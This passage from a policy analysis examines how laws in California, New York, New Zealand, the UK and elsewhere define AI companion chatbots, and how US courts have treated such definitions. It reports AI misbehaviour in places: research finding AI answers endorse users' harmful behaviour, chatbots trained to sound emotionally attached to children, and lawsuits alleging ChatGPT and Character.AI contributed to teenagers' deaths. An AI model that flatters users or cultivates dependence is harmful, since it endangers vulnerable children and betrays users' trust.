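Other figures seem much higher. According to a Minnesota government report cited by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, roughly half of teenagers use companion chatbots, with 24% using them at least weekly and 11% daily. But only 9% of teenagers use Character.AI, so half are unlikely to be using dedicated companion apps. The figure probably includes general-purpose chatbots, occasional playful use, or both. Legislators who cite it to support a law that covers only companion apps may therefore overestimate how many children the law would help.

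Counting messages gives a different impression. In an analysis of ChatGPT use that OpenAI published in 2025, only 1.9% of messages concerned relationships and personal reflection. The analysis excluded under-18s. Even among adults, the share of people who send such messages can be larger than the share of messages, because someone who confides in ChatGPT once may also ask it for thirty recipes.

In the British consultation, 80% of those who answered the full version and 68% of respondents aged 16 to 21 saw particular risks in chatbots that mimic friendship. Because people chose whether to respond, these figures are better evidence of how strong the concern is than of how common it is.

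### How much an exclusion leaves out

These surveys allow a rough estimate of how much companion use falls outside a law like New Zealand's. Pew found that about 590 of every 1,000 American teenagers use ChatGPT and 90 use Character.AI. Multiplying each number by the share of that product's users who use it for companionship gives its number of companion users.

The calculation needs some assumptions, because neither survey reports companion use separately for each product:

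- ChatGPT stands in for all general-purpose assistants, and Character.AI for all companion products.
- Either 9% or 19% of ChatGPT users seek companionship. The lower figure is Ofcom's, for British users of any chatbot. The higher one is Pew's 12% of all teenagers divided by the 64% who use chatbots, and it treats emotional support as companionship.
- Either half or all of Character.AI's users seek companionship. These two figures are guesses.

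| Share seeking companionship: ChatGPT / Character.AI | Companion users on ChatGPT | Companion users on Character.AI | Share left out by an exclusion for general-purpose assistants |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 9% / 50% | 53 | 45 | 54% |
| 9% / 100% | 53 | 90 | 37% |
| 19% / 50% | 112 | 45 | 71% |
| 19% / 100% | 112 | 90 | 55% |

The exclusion leaves out between a third and three quarters of companion use, counted by users, because ChatGPT has more than six times as many teenage users as Character.AI. Even with the lower figure for ChatGPT, the exclusion leaves out most companion use unless at least 59% of Character.AI's users use it for companionship.

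The true share may now be higher. The table omits Gemini and Meta AI, which would add to the general-purpose total. In addition, at the end of October 2025, a few weeks after Pew finished its survey, Character.AI announced a ban on under-18s. Some of those children presumably moved to smaller companion apps, but others may have gone to an assistant they already had.

Counting hours instead of users could reverse the result. If each companion user on Character.AI spends five times as long there as a companion user spends on ChatGPT, the share left out in the first row falls from 54% of users to 19% of hours. A legislature that cares most about the heaviest use therefore has a better case for concentrating on companion apps than the table suggests. But it would need data on time and dependence by product, which companies have and the surveys above don't provide.

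### The test services under each definition

| Test service | California (both laws) | New York's first law | New Zealand's companion category | UK breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One user, no web access | Probably covered | Depends on unprompted emotional questions | Excluded | Covered |
| With web search | Probably covered | Same | Excluded | Covered |
| With group chats or a feed | Probably covered | Same | Probably excluded | Covered |
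| Published characters | Covered | Probably covered | Probably covered | Covered |
| Inside a messaging app | Probably covered | Same as other assistants | Excluded if general-purpose | Probably covered |
| School tutor | Depends on how freely it chats | Probably not covered | Excluded | Unclear |
| Agent on social media | Only if it also works as a companion | Probably not covered | Probably excluded | Unclear |

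These laws apply in almost the same way whether or not an assistant has web search or group chats, which is a clear improvement on the UK's Online Safety Act. They also cover private conversations, which most social media definitions do not.

Sites with published characters are easiest to classify under California's law. New Zealand's test is harder to apply to them, because a site could say its primary purpose is storytelling, and for some users that would be true. Adam's Law tells companies to prevent chatbots from claiming to children that they are capable of emotion, and a character called Luna who says she is sad might be making that claim. It would be more sensible to treat her words as a line in a story, unless she steps out of the story and insists that she really is sad, because a stricter reading would also stop a chatbot from playing a worried detective for a 12-year-old.

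Adam's Law exempts colleges and universities that offer a chatbot only for educational use, but has no equivalent exemption for primary and secondary schools. A tutoring chatbot that only marks fractions wouldn't meet the law's definition of a companion, but one that remembers a pupil's hobbies and asks about her weekend might. The two-hour limit could then disrupt a revision day. The British exemption for business chatbots doesn't mention schools either, although the government accepts that chatbots with a human persona can, under supervision, help children practise a foreign language.

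These laws fit agents badly, because an agent that returns six sentences about a football team doesn't form a relationship with the user. But most agents are a function of an assistant that can also chat, so a definition based on a system's capabilities would cover the whole product. The UK has not yet decided whether such a product counts as a "chatbot" while it is performing a task such as booking a train ticket.

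### The case for leaving general-purpose assistants out

The strongest reasons for excluding these assistants are practical. Children use them to understand homework, find information and learn to use a technology that their future employers will probably expect them to know. If a rule made every provider treat its product as a companion, children could lose some of these benefits because of a minority of conversations.

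Newsom made a version of this argument when he vetoed AB 1064. *AB 1064* (California Legislature, 2025) would have prohibited offering children a companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm or having sexually explicit interactions with them. Newsom thought this could amount to banning the technology for minors. He had a point, since no company can promise that a model which will discuss anything is incapable of a harmful reply, and so the only fully safe response would have been to exclude children.

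An exclusion also makes more sense when the law sets a minimum age. New Zealand's bill would keep under-16s from having accounts on the services it covers. If it covered ChatGPT, a 15-year-old would lose an account she used for help with chemistry as well as for confiding at night. A legislature using only an age limit is right to be careful about which services it covers.

However, the harm often involves the excluded products. Adam Raine used ChatGPT, so Adam's Law would not have applied to the product he used if California had excluded general-purpose assistants. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that OpenAI's chief executive has promoted ChatGPT's ability to act like a friend, so it would be strange to treat companionship as a use that the product's maker does not know about.

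Some of the risks also have little to do with romance or personas. The committee cites research by Stanford computer scientists, who found that AI answers endorsed users' deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49% more often than people's answers did. Even one conversation with an overly agreeable AI made participants less willing to make up after a quarrel. A child could get such answers from a homework assistant as easily as from an app with an anime avatar.

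An exclusion for general-purpose products gives companies a reason to relabel their apps. A companion app could add a calculator, a translator and an essay planner, then describe itself as general-purpose. A regulator would probably recognize the crudest attempts, but it would find it harder to classify an app that did all of these things well and had also been trained to make users love it.

The case for an exclusion is therefore strong when a law imposes a ban and much weaker when it imposes only narrow duties. Telling children that they are talking to a machine, referring a suicidal child to a helpline and refusing sexual role-play do not stop anyone from using a chatbot to learn chemistry. OpenAI supported Adam's Law even though the definition very probably covers ChatGPT, and said that the law keeps useful tools available to young people. However, a large company can absorb the costs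 more easily than a start-up, and industry groups opposed the version before the committee in July as too prescriptive. Under the final law, companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue do not need independent safety audits until 2032. This helps start-ups, but it also delays audits for the many companion apps that start-ups run.

A wide definition can still indirectly lead companies to exclude children. Under Adam's Law, a company that bars under-18s avoids most of the duties, though it must determine users' ages and publish how it does so. A provider with few teenage customers may decide that serving them isn't worth the effort of complying. It can skip the age checks by giving every user the protections meant for children, but these include a two-hour limit that few adults would accept.

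### Borrowing from social media law

Much of this legislation borrows minimum ages, time limits, muted notifications and parental controls from social media laws. Critics object that these measures have worked poorly where governments have tried them, and would work even worse for chatbots because chatbots differ from social media.

The objection is strongest for minimum ages. In Australia, most of the children who no longer had social media accounts kept using the platforms without one, and many others had never faced an age check. Chatbots are at least as easy to reach through a parent's account or a browser. DSIT cites research by the charity Internet Matters in which 32% of British children admitted getting past an age check, most often by entering a false date of birth. A chatbot ban that relied on the same checks would probably have the same weaknesses.

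Time limits also suit chatbots less well than endless feeds. A feed does harm largely by taking up time, so less of it is usually better, but with an assistant the content of the conversation matters more. A child whose chatbot told her for forty minutes a night that nobody else understands her would be well within California's limits, while a child using one for a school project on volcanoes might exceed them. The daily limit covers only one company's chatbots, so a child could also switch to another company's when her time ran out.

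The British government tested limits on social media with about 300 teenagers. Some had a 15-minute daily limit for each app, some had an overnight curfew, some had no social media apps, and the rest had no change. Those with restrictions generally reported better sleep and concentration, and families found the curfew the most workable. Some of the children tried to get round the rules or felt cut off from their friends. The trial relied on interviews and lasted only four weeks, so the evidence is modest. It is still relevant to chatbots, because talking to one late at night can take away as much sleep as scrolling through a social media feed.

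The evidence for default settings is stronger. When Ofcom tested safety settings on a mock social media platform, 95% of participants still had them on at the end. People may behave differently on a real app, particularly with a companion they miss. Even so, Adam's Law sensibly turns memory and notifications off by default, and its parental lock makes these settings harder to undo than those in Ofcom's test.

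Reminders that a chatbot isn't human are less effective than they seem. Research quoted by the Assembly committee suggests that users of companion chatbots often know they aren't talking to a person and find the relationship meaningful anyway, so they would learn nothing new from a notice every three hours.

The rules on what a chatbot may say draw least on social media law. An AI company can train its model to flatter children less and test whether the training worked, while a social media platform has no such control over what its users say to each other. There is hardly any evidence yet of how well these rules work, and the main Californian ones don't take effect until July 2027.

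## How American courts have treated each kind of definition

A company can ask a US court to block a child safety law as a restriction on speech. The First Amendment protects speech from government interference, including much of what websites publish and what children read there. NetChoice, the trade group that challenged California's design code, has sued over many of these laws and often disputes the scope definition first. If the definition is unconstitutional, every duty that depends on it may become unenforceable too.

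### How wording affects a law's chances

A law is content-based if it applies to speech because of its topic or message. Courts apply strict scrutiny to such laws, which means the government must prove that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws pass. A content-neutral law faces only intermediate scrutiny, which requires it to serve an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. A rule for websites that discuss dieting would be content-based, while a rule for websites that send notifications after midnight probably wouldn't.

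It is harder to tell whether purpose tests are content-based. The Supreme Court held in *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015) that a law can be content-based if it defines speech by its "function or purpose". In *City of Austin v. Reagan National Advertising* (2022), it indicated that defining speech this way is a problem mainly when the purpose is a substitute for a topic. Australia's minimum age law covers services with a significant social purpose and exempts education and professional networking, so it could be challenged on this ground in an American court.

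A law can also be void for vagueness if people of ordinary intelligence can't tell what it prohibits, or if it invites arbitrary enforcement. Courts apply this rule more strictly to laws that affect speech, because people who are unsure what a law forbids tend to say less.

A definition based on content can survive a constitutional challenge. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that required websites to check visitors' ages if more than a third of their material was sexual material harmful to minors. The Court applied intermediate scrutiny, reasoning that children have no right to see that material and that the burden on adults who had to prove their age was incidental. The ruling helps legislators much less with social media or AI assistants, where children have a constitutional right to see most of the speech.

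Whether a law survives also depends on the type of lawsuit. In a facial challenge, a company asks the court to strike down a law for everyone, while in an as-applied challenge it objects only to the law's effect on itself. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court required facial challengers to show that a law's unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. They must first establish everything the law covers. NetChoice has since lost several appeals for lack of this evidence, so a law that has survived one challenge may still lose to a different plaintiff.

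### Social media and its exemptions

Many state laws define social media by social interaction and leave out websites with other functions. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2026), a ruling on California's design code, the Ninth Circuit appeals court lists seven decisions in which trial judges found such definitions content-based. The Mississippi judge objected that the state's law treated social interaction differently from news, sports, commerce and online games. Utah's law distinguished websites where people interact socially from those where they shop, read the news or educate themselves.

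Ohio's law covers services that let users interact socially, build a profile, list their connections and post content for others, if the services target children under 16 or can reasonably be expected to attract them as users. These services need a parent's consent before a child under 16 can have an account. The law exempts websites where users can only review products or comment on stories from an "established and widely recognized" news outlet. A trial judge blocked the law in April 2025, ruling that it was vague and that these exemptions made it content-based.

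The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Ohio, reversed that decision in June 2026 in *NetChoice, LLC v. Yost* (2026). According to the legal blog Internet Cases, the court agreed that the law was content-based but found it narrowly tailored to protecting children, a rare result under strict scrutiny. Judge Eric Clay called parental consent a "marginal burden" in the lead opinion, as the Associated Press (2026) reported. But one of the three judges joined only in the result and another dissented, so it is unclear how much of Clay's reasoning other courts will follow.

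Calvert (2026) argued in *Flawed Appellate Decision Upholding an Online Parental-Consent Mandate Merits Reversal* that the ruling was wrong. In October, NetChoice said it would take the case to the Supreme Court, according to MediaPost's *NetChoice To SCOTUS* (2026).

Georgia also won on appeal in October 2026, but the ruling offers drafters little guidance because it rested on gaps in NetChoice's case. Georgia's law requires a parent's consent before an under-16 can open a social media account. Reason's *Eleventh Circuit Rejects Netchoice's Challenge to Georgia Law* (2026) quotes the court's complaint that NetChoice had not provided a full list of its members that the law covers. Without that list, the judges couldn't weigh the law's lawful applications against its unlawful ones. They also rejected a finding that "commercially reasonable" was a vague standard for age checks, because the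 trial judge, not NetChoice, had raised the point.

Other states are still losing in court. In June, a federal judge blocked the age checks and parental consent in Nebraska's social media law, which is separate from the state's design code. MediaPost's *Judge Blocks Social Media Law On First Amendment Grounds* (2026) reports that the judge left in place the law's requirement for a dashboard that lets parents monitor a child's posts and messages.

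### Feature definitions in California and Florida

California's law on addictive feeds, SB 976, mentions social media but covers any service with a personalised feed of users' posts as a significant part of what it offers. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2025), the Ninth Circuit decided that the words "social media" didn't make the law content-based, because it applied whether or not a website was for socialising. The 2026 case of the same name concerns a different law.

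SB 976 also exempts websites where users interact only through commercial transactions or reviews. The judges called the exemption "a close question" but accepted it, comparing it with ordinary rules on soliciting business. The trial judge in Ohio had reached the opposite conclusion about an exemption for product reviews. Drafters who want to exempt online shops therefore can't be sure that courts will accept even a common exemption.

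NetChoice argued that the word "addictive" made SB 976 too vague. The judges accepted that a ban on "addictive" algorithms might be vague if the law said nothing more, but SB 976 defines an addictive feed by how it selects posts rather than relying on the word's ordinary meaning. The facial challenge failed for lack of evidence, partly because nobody had established whether the law covered websites such as ESPN, Airbnb and chess.com.

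A law can safely use a feature to define its scope and still have trouble restricting it. The same judges blocked a rule that hid like counts from children by default. They reasoned that the rule depended on the message, because a platform could show a child a post but not tell her how many people liked it. They also said California had less restrictive options, such as encouraging voluntary filters. However, a rule that made children's accounts private by default passed intermediate scrutiny. The trial judge had already blocked default limits on notifications at certain hours, and California did not appeal that decision.

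Meta, TikTok and Google then brought as-applied challenges, each with evidence about how its feed worked. The Ninth Circuit had suggested that an algorithm is more likely to be expressive if it follows human editorial directions, and less likely if it only gives users what their behaviour suggests they want. All three companies said their feeds conveyed a message, roughly that the user would find the posts interesting.

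Judge Edward Davila of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected this argument in *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). He described such a feed as "merely a mirror" of users' perceived interests, because the algorithm predicts what will hold their attention without understanding the posts. The employees' choice to maximise engagement didn't help the companies' argument.

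The comparison with a mirror is useful but not conclusive, because a magazine editor also guesses what readers want, and nobody thinks the magazine loses its protection when she guesses well. Davila answers that an editor judges the articles, while the algorithm evaluates the users. Calvert (2026) objected in *A California Showdown Over Platforms’ Expressive Rights, Users’ Interests, and Personalized Algorithmic Feeds* that the ruling also makes it harder for children to find lawful content efficiently. Later in August, Davila refused to block the law while the companies appeal, according to MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026).

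Florida's law bars under-14s from social media accounts and requires parental consent at 14 and 15. It applies only to platforms that meet all of these conditions:

- Users can upload content or view other users' content or activity.
- At least 10% of daily users under 16 spend an average of two hours or more there on the days they use it.
- The platform uses algorithms that select content based on user data.
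- It has at least one listed feature, such as infinite scrolling, autoplay or push notifications.

In October 2026, an appeals court found that this definition was probably content-neutral. MediaPost's *Florida Social Media Restrictions Likely Constitutional, Court Rules* (2026) quotes the court as saying that Truth Social was "just as likely as Instagram to be affected". The judges also thought the law would probably pass intermediate scrutiny, according to the Free Speech Center's *Fla. wins key ruling allowing it to enforce law* (2026). Florida received stronger support than Georgia because the judges considered whether the restrictions themselves were justified. Florida can enforce the law while the case returns to the trial court.

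Florida's definition might cover some chatbots, because it doesn't require an app that lets users upload content to also show them other users' content. An AI companion could meet the other conditions if it sent notifications, used children's data to choose content, and had enough young users who talked to it for two hours a day. Its maker could argue that generating replies is different from "selecting" content. An assistant that children mostly use for ten minutes of homework would not meet the time condition.

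### "Likely to be accessed" and "materially detrimental"

California's design code applies to services "likely to be accessed by children". NetChoice argued that this audience test was content-based because a company has to look at what it publishes to decide whether children will like it. The trial judge agreed and blocked the whole law.

The Ninth Circuit reversed that part of the decision in March 2026. The law lists six signs that a service has a young audience, and the judges read it as requiring only one. Two of the signs depend on evidence of who uses the service, so a company can apply them without looking at the service's content. California's examples included taxi, ticketing and payment apps, which might have many young users but publish little expressive content. NetChoice had concentrated on publishers and social media, so it hadn't shown how the definition worked across all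 the services it covers.

The judges did not decide whether the other signs are constitutional. Checking for cartoons, celebrities who appeal to children, or advertisements marketed to them may require a company to examine content. This uncertainty may not matter much for a general-purpose assistant, because surveys and the company's own data can show that many children use it.

California had less success defending the words its design code uses to describe harm. The code prohibits a company from using a child's personal information in a way it knows, or has reason to know, is "materially detrimental" to the child's health or well-being. The state gave clear examples, such as using data to connect a child with someone who wants to abuse her. The judges were more concerned that the wording left unclear whether sleep loss, distraction or hurt feelings would count. The words "a child" added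 to the problem, because a company with millions of young users might be liable for the reaction of only one.

The courts also rejected the phrase "best interests of children". It works in a custody case, where a judge hears evidence about one child and decides where that child should live, but a company has to decide in advance what is best for every child who might use its product. An American legislature that copied this standard from the British Children's Code would have to define it much more precisely.

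The ruling therefore leaves the definition in place but removes many of the duties. According to Cooley's *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2026), California still can't enforce the main restrictions on using children's data or the ban on manipulative design. An earlier ruling had already blocked the requirement to assess and reduce risks. The state is no longer barred from enforcing other duties, including those requiring companies to make settings private by default and to either estimate users' ages or give everyone children's protections.

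NetChoice counts five of the six provisions it challenged as still blocked. Holland & Knight (2026) says the rest may not take effect soon either, because California agreed to a temporary stay of enforcement during an earlier round of the case. The firm also notes that other states' design codes use the terms the court rejected.

The blocked rules are some of the most important for an AI assistant. They include the default limit on profiling, which would be the obvious rule to apply to an assistant's memory.

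### Lawsuits that need no scope definition

Families can also sue under general liability rules, which apply even if no legislature has defined social media or a companion chatbot. In a negligence case, they must show that a company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. In a strict product liability case, they can win by proving that a product had a defective design or lacked a necessary warning, even if its maker was careful.

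Internet companies' two main defences are the First Amendment and Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law that prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher of what other people post. Plaintiffs therefore usually sue over a platform's own design choices, such as an endless feed, rather than the videos in it. The Eleventh Circuit made a similar distinction when it upheld Georgia's limits on advertising to children, which regulate platforms' own conduct.

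In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. The judge had earlier rejected strict product liability claims in this and related cases because she did not regard the platforms as products, but she allowed the negligence claims to continue.

The verdict matters because jurors blamed the design of two platforms that carry enormous amounts of lawful speech. But it doesn't bind other juries, and a settlement establishes no legal rule. The amount is also tiny for companies of this size, so the financial risk comes from the large number of similar claims.

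Negligence law allows the kind of vague standard that the Ninth Circuit rejected in the design code. "Reasonable care" is no more precise than "best interests", but a jury applies it to one person's history after hearing evidence, much as a family court applies "best interests" to one child. But the jury decides only after the child has been harmed, and companies may not learn what was reasonable until after years of litigation.

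### Is a chatbot's reply speech or a product?

Section 230 looks less useful to chatbot makers, because their own model generates the replies. The First Amendment could matter more, because if a reply is protected speech, a company might avoid liability for it much as a novelist would.

The best-known ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide following months of conversations with characters on Character.AI. The company asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the conversations were protected speech. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the claims. She accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech, but was not prepared at that stage to hold that a language model's output was speech.

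Conway also let the product liability claims proceed, insofar as they concerned defects in the app and not the ideas expressed in it. A missing age check clearly concerns the app's design. But if a chatbot tells a child, "I missed you today," the sentence expresses an idea, and the chatbot may say it because the company trained it to sound attached to its users. Design and expression are harder to separate in a chatbot than in a social network, where the feed is usually separable from the posts, because a chatbot's design largely determines what it says.

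The case will not resolve this problem. Character Technologies and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle in January 2026. Conway's ruling was preliminary and doesn't bind other judges.

Two later cases involve general-purpose assistants. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, Adam Raine's parents allege that ChatGPT was defective and OpenAI was negligent. They blame his death on features such as memory, human-like warmth and a tendency to agree with the user. OpenAI denies causing his death, and says that ChatGPT repeatedly directed him to seek help and that he broke its terms of use. In *Gavalas v. Google*, filed in March 2026, a father blames Gemini for the death of his 36-year-old son. These complaints are allegations, but they show that ordinary liability law can apply to assistants that most social media laws leave out, and can protect adults as well as children.

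The Ninth Circuit's reasoning about feeds may help chatbot makers on the speech question. Companies write detailed instructions about how their assistants should talk and what they should refuse, which looks more like human editorial direction than ranking videos by expected viewing time does. The same argument could hurt them on fault, since a company that carefully shapes its model's personality can't easily claim that a harmful pattern of replies was an accident. The Ninth Circuit called artificial intelligence "a doctrinal and factual question mark all its own".

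### Definitions that survive and definitions that reach assistants

| Kind of definition | Position in court by December 2026 | Does it cover a one-to-one assistant? |
|---|---|---|
| Social media, with exemptions for other subjects | Disputed: several trial judges found it content-based, but Ohio and Georgia won on appeal | No |
| Listed design features | Strong so far: appeal courts found California's and Florida's definitions content-neutral | California's doesn't; Florida's might if children use the assistant heavily |
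| Likely audience | Survived a facial challenge, though some of the signs remain in doubt | Yes |
| Unspecified harm to a child | Too vague in California's design code | Yes, where a law is enforceable |

Definitions based on a service's features have fared best in court, but they mostly don't cover AI assistants. The audience test does cover assistants and has survived so far, but many of the duties California attached to it have not survived.

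*The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws* (Johnson, 2026) treats the two California rulings as a guide for legislators. The guide is less reliable than it looks, because Johnson filed a brief supporting California and NetChoice lost much of both cases for lack of evidence. Still, under these rulings a law is easier to defend if it defines its scope by who uses a service or how the service works, and describes each duty precisely. For example, a rule that an assistant must keep its memory off by default for children is less vulnerable to a vagueness claim than a rule that it must serve children's best interests.

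Texas's app store law affects assistants in another way, because a child would normally need a parent's consent to download a chatbot app. In July 2026 the Supreme Court let Texas enforce the law while lawsuits continue, according to NPR's *Supreme Court lets Texas restrict minors' access to app stores* (2026). The justices gave no reasons, so the order offers no guidance on wording. The law also doesn't regulate what happens after a parent consents.

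California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, excludes some game characters based on which topics they can discuss, so a company could argue that the definition is content-based, much as NetChoice did with exemptions for news and sport. Excluding characters that can't remember a player between sessions would avoid this objection, but it would exclude them even if they gave dangerous advice within a single session.

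The rules in Adam's Law have very different chances of surviving a court challenge. Its default time limit resembles SB 976's limit of one hour a day on addictive feeds, which Davila declined to block, but its ban on push notifications resembles the notification limits he blocked. The rules against a chatbot claiming to have emotions or flattering a child are the most vulnerable, because they depend directly on what the chatbot says. If courts decide that a chatbot's replies are speech, California will probably have to defend those rules under strict scrutiny. A company could also challenge the phrase "disproportionate to the context" as vague.

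## The case for specific rules, open standards and powers to amend

American judges have so far accepted precise duties more readily than vague ones. Legislators in countries with weaker constitutional limits have more choice. Some people advise them to write specific rules that set out exactly what companies must do. Others prefer open standards, such as a duty of care, and would leave regulators and courts to work out the details. The UK has recently tried to get both precision and speed by letting ministers rewrite specific rules without a new Act of Parliament.

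### The argument for specific rules

The case for specific rules rests on three claims:

1. Companies can tell from a specific rule what they have to do.
2. This makes the rule cheap to follow and easy to enforce.
3. New technology will eventually make the rule out of date, but legislators will then have to look at the problem again, and can write a better rule.

The claim that specific rules are clearer is mostly right. *Technology Neutrality in Internet, Telecoms and Data Protection Regulation* (2015), a law journal article, compares rules that require a particular component with "performance standards", which specify only a result. Companies can easily understand the first kind, but a performance standard can leave them unsure which technology would satisfy it, and small companies find this hardest. For example, a start-up can quickly switch off notifications for under-16s, but it may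 need legal advice before it can comply with a duty to prevent foreseeable harm.

Regulators also seem to prefer clear instructions. Lorna Woods, who helped to develop the duty of care, told peers in November 2026 that she had expected Ofcom to go further even without explicit instructions from Parliament. Instead, its codes concentrate on what the Online Safety Act specifically mentions, such as takedown systems and age checks, according to the Communications and Digital Committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026). Her evidence is more persuasive because she still favours a duty of care.

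Damian Collins, a former minister for the bill, gave the same committee an example of the disputes that open wording can cause. He believes the Act requires platforms to look for illegal content before anyone complains, and he objected to Ofcom's view that it doesn't. They disagree about this central duty three years after the Act passed. According to Collins, Canada's proposed Safe Social Media Act avoids the dispute by stating expressly that companies have no obligation to scan proactively. That may be the wrong policy, but companies would know what the law requires of them.

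However, a specific rule isn't always simple, and applying a complicated one can take as much work as applying a vague standard. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) separates how detailed a law is from when somebody decides its content. There, a rule gets its content before people act, and a standard gets it afterwards, when a regulator or court judges what they did. Adam's Law in California is mostly a set of rules in this sense, but a company has to work through default settings, exceptions for older teenagers and a parental lock before it knows how its chatbot's memory should behave.

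The claim that legislators will revisit the law is the weakest of the three. Its best-known defender is Paul Ohm, an American law professor. In *The Argument Against Technology-Neutral Surveillance Laws* (2010), he argued that a law tied to one technology forces legislators to reconsider when the technology changes, whereas a neutral law still applies to situations nobody debated. On this view, a legislature that restricted endless feeds in 2024 should have to hold a new debate before it restricts conversations with AI.

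The Netherlands and Germany each took one of these approaches to the theft of electricity. In 1921 the Dutch Supreme Court had to decide whether electricity could be stolen under a provision written for physical goods. Leenes, a Dutch professor of technology regulation, explains that the court looked at the provision's purpose, which was to protect an owner's assets, and decided that electricity was similar enough to physical goods. German courts had earlier refused to stretch their theft law in this way, so in 1900 the German parliament created a separate offence.

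The German case went as Ohm would have hoped, but the victims were power companies, which, unlike a lonely 13-year-old with an AI companion, could easily explain their losses to legislators. The UK's chatbot gap also only partly supports Ohm. The narrow wording of the Online Safety Act did make ministers reconsider, but they proposed a change only after the Grok scandal, more than a year after Ofcom had written to companies about chatbots. Legislators may reconsider a law when a problem reaches the news, which can be long after the law stopped working.

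### When a specific rule pays for itself

Whatever form a law takes, somebody has to find out which precautions make sense. The people who write a rule do this once, whereas a standard leaves every company to do it for itself, and a regulator or court may do it again if there is a dispute. A rule therefore takes more work to write and less to apply, and is worth writing if companies will apply it often enough.

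If technology is changing, they also have to do so before the rule goes out of date. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that:

- a rule costs £2 million to research and write, and a standard costs £200,000
- each time a company works out what the law requires of it, this costs £2,000 under the rule and £20,000 under the standard.

The rule costs £1.8 million more to write and saves £18,000 each time a company applies it, so it breaks even after 100 applications (£1.8 million ÷ £18,000). If 40 companies each apply it once a year, that takes two and a half years.

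| How long the rule lasts | Applications a year needed to break even | Result with 40 applications a year |
|---|---:|---:|
| 5 years | 20 | £1.8 million saved |
| 4 years | 25 | £1.08 million saved |
| 2.5 years | 40 | Breaks even |
| 2 years | 50 | £360,000 lost |
| 1 year | 100 | £1.08 million lost |

Faster technical change leaves less time to reach the same total of 100 applications. A rule that lasts five years needs 20 companies to apply it each year, while a rule that lasts one year needs 100.

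The number of companies matters as much as the speed of change. If only 12 companies offered general-purpose assistants, a rule just for them would take more than eight years to break even, and few people would expect a rule about AI to last that long. A rule that also applied to hundreds of small companion apps could break even within months. This is a reason to use standards for a few large companies and rules for many small ones.

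Replacing a rule is slightly harder to justify than writing the first one. The standard is still in force and costs nothing more to write, so a new £2 million rule breaks even after about 111 applications. If updating the old rule costs only £500,000, the update breaks even after 28, which 40 companies would reach in a little over eight months. The economic argument for letting ministers amend rules is that updating a rule can cost much less than replacing it.

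The calculation leaves out harm to children, which matters most. A rule may be easy to apply and still miss a dangerous product. The calculation also assumes that applying a standard always takes the same amount of work, though the work should decrease as a regulator publishes decisions. After eSafety explained why it thought Pinterest was outside Australia's minimum age law, the company behind the next app for collecting images had less to work out.

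A standard that requires only what is "reasonably practicable" also gives companies an incentive to exaggerate how much a precaution would cost, since they usually know this better than the regulator does. This drawback is harder to quantify. A fixed rule to turn off notifications removes the incentive once the rule is in force, although companies can still exaggerate while legislators are writing it.

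### The argument for open standards

Supporters of open standards think that broad wording will still apply as technology changes, that it will treat services with similar risks alike, and that regulators and courts will fill in the details sensibly.

The claim that broad wording lasts has powerful supporters. Jeremy Wright was the minister responsible when the British government published its original online safety plans in 2019. He told the Communications and Digital Committee that a list of dos and don'ts for online platforms becomes out of date "almost as soon as you have finished writing it". He still thinks a duty of care was the right choice.

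But a law can continue to apply while its meaning becomes unclear. In *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007), the Australian legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses explained that new technology can create a need for new law, make it uncertain how existing law applies, leave existing law covering too much or too little, or make it obsolete. Open wording is good at preventing obsolescence and can reduce under-coverage, but it does little about uncertainty and may make it worse. For example, Australia's duty of care plainly covers an assistant that talks to a child every evening, but it is much less clear how many friendly evening messages the duty allows.

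The claim about equal treatment depends on what "technology-neutral" means. *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?* (Koops, 2006) examined the phrase as one of several popular slogans about regulating information technology. *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality* (Reed, 2007) found that its supporters used it in "a number of divergent senses". Some want a law to protect people equally well whatever technology they use. Others mainly want the law not to give one technology a commercial advantage over another, or want its wording not to become outdated.

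A law can be neutral in one of these senses but not another. The Online Safety Act's definition of a user-to-user service doesn't mention websites, apps or any kind of device, so its wording should last. Yet the Act protects a child less from a chatbot's private reply than from the same words in another user's post.

Equal protection may therefore require different rules for different technologies. Children on a social network need protection from strangers, while children using an assistant need protection from what the company has trained its model to say. Australia's Parliament seems to have reached a similar conclusion when it added a rule on emotionally intimate chatbots to a law that otherwise avoids naming technologies. Whether a neutral law should mention chatbots depends on which kind of neutrality the legislature wants.

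Regulators have a mixed record of filling in the details. Wright complained that the Online Safety Act already allows more action than Ofcom is prepared to take. In written evidence quoted by Smith, Ofcom accepted that critics find it slow, but explained that it has to consult, base its decisions on robust evidence, take account of human rights law and let companies respond. Smith thinks giving a regulator so much discretion makes such constraints necessary, since without them it could do almost anything.

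An open standard can therefore move the delay from Parliament to the regulator. The Online Safety Act became law in October 2023, and the House of Commons Library expects full implementation only by mid-2027. The Act combines open standards with many specific definitions and duties, but much of the wait has been for Ofcom's codes and guidance.

Woods urged the committee to be patient because enforcement is only beginning, so nobody can yet judge the system properly, and because companies have less reason to comply with a law they expect Parliament to replace soon. Her point about compliance applies equally to specific rules that change every year.

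### Giving ministers the power to amend

If specific rules are clearer but go out of date, one compromise is to write specific rules and give ministers the power to amend them. This works if ministers can act faster than Parliament and use the power for the purpose Parliament intended, and if a parliamentary vote on their changes is enough of a check.

In late April 2026, the UK Parliament passed two Acts on this model. Both add powers to the Online Safety Act, but the powers are quite different.

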